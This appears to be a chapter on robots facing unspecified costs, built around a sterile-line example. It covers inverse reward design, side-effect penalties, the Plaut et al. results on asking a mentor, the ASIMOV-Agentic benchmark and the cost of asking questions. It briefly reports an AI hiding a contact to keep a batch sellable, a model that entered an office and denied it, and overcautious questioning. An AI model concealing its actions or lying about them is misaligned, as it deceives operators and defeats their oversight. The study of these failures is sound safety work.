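If a designer overlooks lava when writing a reward, a robot that follows the reward as written will cross the lava, but planning for the worst plausible reward makes it take a detour. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of planning helped robots avoid terrain that the designer had overlooked.

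Suppose a designer writes a reward that counts only time for ordinary zones, and the plant later moves the robot to a sterile one. If the robot is told the zone's class, it can infer that the reward is uninformative there. It then keeps considering a wide range of possible penalties for brushing against something, and takes a slower path.

Inverse reward design fails if the designer considered the sterile zone but did not know what a brush costs. Suppose a brush is equally likely to cost nothing or $400,000. A designer who knew that it cost $400,000 would almost never write a reward that favors the fast path, because that path would then cost $37.60 more on average. With β at 1 per dollar, the written reward therefore lowers the probability of the $400,000 cost from 50% to less than 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the designer's ignorance becomes strong evidence that brushes are free. The method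 protects against situations the designer overlooked, but it can make matters worse when the designer overlooked a cost in a familiar situation.

Lava also looks different from dirt. If the two zones look the same and the robot has no record of their class, it cannot detect that it has left the situations its designer considered.

Planning for the worst case can also waste money. If a brush could plausibly cost up to $10 million, the robot takes the 13-second path, which wastes 64 cents per transfer if the true cost is $400,000. The robot would avoid a harmless new floor covering just as it avoids lava.

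### Penalties on side effects and lost options

Another approach leaves the true reward alone and penalizes the robot for changing more than its task requires. A robot told to cross a room should then avoid breaking a vase that nobody mentioned. In the simplest version,

score = task reward − λ × change from a baseline,

where the baseline is usually what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

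Some versions measure lost options instead of physical change. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes an action for making other states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. A broken vase counts because the robot can never get back to a room with an intact one. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, gives the robot a set of extra goals and compares how well it could still achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing:

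penalty = average over the goals of |Q_goal(action) − Q_goal(nothing)|.

Here Q_goal is the return the robot could still expect on that goal. These penalties suit unknown costs because the designer does not have to list everything that matters.

These penalties can all miss a brush against the barrier. Suppose the penalty is λ dollars for each millimeter that the robot moves anything other than the tray, and a brush moves the barrier by a hundredth of a millimeter. For the penalty to reach the break-even price of about $20,200, λ would have to be about $2 million per millimeter. Nudging a loose cable by one millimeter would then incur a $2 million penalty, though it might do no harm. Institutional cost has little to do with how far anything moves, so no value of λ gives the right penalty in both cases.

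A penalty for lost options does no better if the robot's model is purely physical. After a contact, the robot can still put every tray where it could before, but the plant has lost the option of selling the batch. The penalty counts that loss only if the model includes batch status and how contact affects it. A designer who can add those two facts does not need to know the price, which helps when the price is unknown. But the penalty still does not measure severity, since losing a $200,000 batch and losing a $20 tray could each count as one lost option.

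The wording of the added fact also matters. If the model treats a batch as sellable until staff discover the contact, hiding the contact preserves the option to sell the batch.

### When questions can become rare

Neither method lets the robot learn the cost. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts with an agent that can learn only by trying things. The agent cannot find out whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous without risking a catastrophe, which the paper defines as any irreparable harm.

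The model adds a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes an action's payoff, which is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, and the goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. In most learning theory, only the average regret per step has to approach zero, which would allow the number of disasters to grow with the square root of T, reaching 1,000 in a million steps.

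The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's answer for a similar input makes the outcome worse by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

The paper shows that these assumptions are not enough. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. As a rough example, a robot might face a million tray designs with no common pattern, each with two paths, only one of them safe. If it asks about 10,000 designs and guesses on the rest, it will get about 495,000 wrong. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the plant, the plant will almost certainly be ruined.

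The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the mentor always takes the careful path in sterile zones and the fast path elsewhere, one answer for each kind of zone is enough to learn the rule. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of questions both approach zero.

"Simple enough" has two definitions. The stricter is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. Even a rule with a single threshold fails this test. Suppose the mentor takes the fast path whenever the clearance exceeds some value, and the robot has learned that the mentor takes the careful path at 3.0 mm and the fast path at 3.4 mm. An adversary can always choose the next clearance from the gap between the known answers, and so keep forcing mistakes.

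The second condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs it can label in every possible pattern, and that the inputs do not cluster too tightly in any small region. A threshold rule meets this condition. If clearances are spread evenly over 10 mm, only 4% of transfers fall in that gap, and each question narrows the gap.

The product of payoffs is a poor measure for the sterile line because even a good mentor eventually brushes the barrier. A mentor who always takes the careful path has less than a 0.005% chance of completing 10 million transfers without a brush. The robot's regret cannot exceed that chance, so even a robot that always took the fast path would have a regret below 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar bound for the sum of payoffs. On the line, this bound means the expected number of brushes beyond the mentor's approaches zero.

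### Irreversible consequences

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent must also earn a high reward, its actions affect which situations it meets next, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The paper proves that the average regret and the rate of help requests can both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

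The extension also changes how performance is measured. Some earlier work compares the agent with a reference policy only from the states the agent has reached. Suppose a robot causes the plant to lose its license. Every later action is equally useless, so by that standard the robot performs perfectly from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each one's own actions determine the states it reaches afterward.

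The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in the description of a situation. Leaving other factors aside, cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 10^(2n+2) times as many steps, or 10,000 times as many with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten. An agent may do much better than its bound, and the agent in the theorem starts with no knowledge, whereas a plant has logs and procedures. But operators cannot use the theorem to estimate how many questions to expect in the first year.

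### A mentor who does not know the cost

Both papers measure the agent against the mentor, who may be wrong. Suppose the mentor on the sterile line watches the video, sees no contact and always recommends the fast path. The robot learns to follow that recommendation, so its regret is zero, but the plant still loses $37.60 on every sterile transfer. Asking the mentor more questions would only make the robot choose the fast path more consistently.

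Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy (2019) in which an agent can do better than its mentor in the long run. The result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. A mentor who does not know about brushes does not meet the safety requirement.

The assumptions can also fail when the mentor has information the robot lacks. If the mentor looks up the zone's class and the robot sees only the camera image, the mentor gives different answers for identical inputs. The distance between those inputs is zero, so local generalization would require the two answers to be equally safe, and they are not. Asking the mentor can help the robot generalize only if the robot's inputs include the zone's class.

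In both models the mentor always has an answer and gives it as an action. A plant should also accept "I don't know" and pass the question on to whoever has the fact. A shift supervisor can look up a zone's class, but the person who manages the contract is more likely to know the price of losing a customer. Asking for the price is also more informative than asking what to do. If the mentor answers "careful", the robot learns only that the mentor thinks a brush costs between about $20,200 and about $1.1 million. If nobody knows the exact price, a range like that may still be enough to choose a path.

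Delay can also be valuable when the robot may have touched something. In the earlier event tree, a brush costs an average of $275,000 if staff find it before the batch leaves the plant and $900,000 if they find it afterward. If the chance of a contact is 1%, holding the batch until someone checks is worth up to $6,250. The same reasoning applies even if nobody has worked out the full cost of a recall, as long as staff know it is worse than a delay.

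### ASIMOV-Agentic

Whether current robot models ask when they should is an empirical question. Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July 2026 together with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests a reasoning model that directs a separate vision-language-action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the reasoning model has to:

- refuse tasks that break operating constraints;
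- intervene in critical events, for example by stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- keep the vision-language-action model from attempting tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training;
- ask for human help when an instruction is ambiguous or the scene is uncertain.

The launch announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), describes the benchmark but gives no scores for it. The results are in a separate safety report, according to *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026). The release does include scores from two other tests, which are easy to mistake for the benchmark results. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model, scored 97.9% on following safety instructions and 93.0% on detecting people within one meter, up from 47.2% and 51.1% for its predecessor. Neither test measures whether the model asks for help. Google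 DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses such as healthcare.

A robot could score perfectly on ASIMOV-Agentic and still not ask about the zone's class on the sterile line. The instruction to move a tray is clear, the scene looks normal and the task is feasible, so none of the listed categories would prompt the question. *ARC* similarly criticizes the benchmark for not addressing what a particular robot is authorized to do at a particular site.

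Asking is only one of several sensible responses. Cui and colleagues' EmbodiSafety benchmark distinguishes between clarifying a request, carrying it out under explicit safety constraints, and escalating to a person because the robot cannot handle the situation safely. On the sterile line, the robot should ask when a zone class is missing, and it can restrict itself to the careful path until it gets an answer. It should escalate a suspected contact to a person.

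Written tests may overstate how well a model will do any of this. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were text, but often did not when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of another 100, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and denied it, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates. The paper attributes much of the problem to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A robot that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one has no reason to ask about it.

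### Too much caution and too many questions

Each question takes time, and whether it is worth asking depends on how long the answer stays valid. Suppose 2% of zones are sterile and the plant may change a zone's class after every 100 transfers, or after every 20. The table shows the average loss per transfer, compared with always knowing the class without having to ask.

| Policy | Class holds for 100 transfers | Class holds for 20 |
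|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always fast | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Never ask, always careful | $1.96 | $1.96 |
| Ask once per possible change | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Ask before every transfer | $30.00 | $30.00 |

Asking once is the best policy in the first case, and never asking is better in the second. A robot that asks before every transfer loses far more than one that ignores sterility. Connecting the robot to the plant's records would beat all four policies, because looking up a record takes almost no effort.

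Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. If a tired supervisor is right only nine times in ten, the loss from asking once per 100 transfers rises from 30 cents to about 57. Asking still loses less than always taking the fast path, but the advantage falls from 45 cents to 18.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the number of clarifying questions and human interventions. A plant testing its own robot should withhold costs, as in the earlier test protocol, and also vary how long each answer stays valid, because the right behavior in the table reverses when an answer is valid for 20 transfers instead of 100.

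Recording answers lets robots ask fewer questions without becoming less careful. If ten robots share a zone and the plant records the first answer, a $30 question at the 5% threshold pays for itself after about two transfers per robot. The record needs an expiry date, or the robots will keep acting on it after the plant reclassifies the zone.

The robot should ask some questions regardless of the value it estimates for them, because that estimate is unreliable for costs it has never encountered. The plant can require a question whenever there is a new zone, tray design or contract, and at random intervals otherwise. At 2 million transfers a year, asking one random question per 10,000 transfers costs $6,000 annually, which is less than a single brush costs even in its least expensive outcome.
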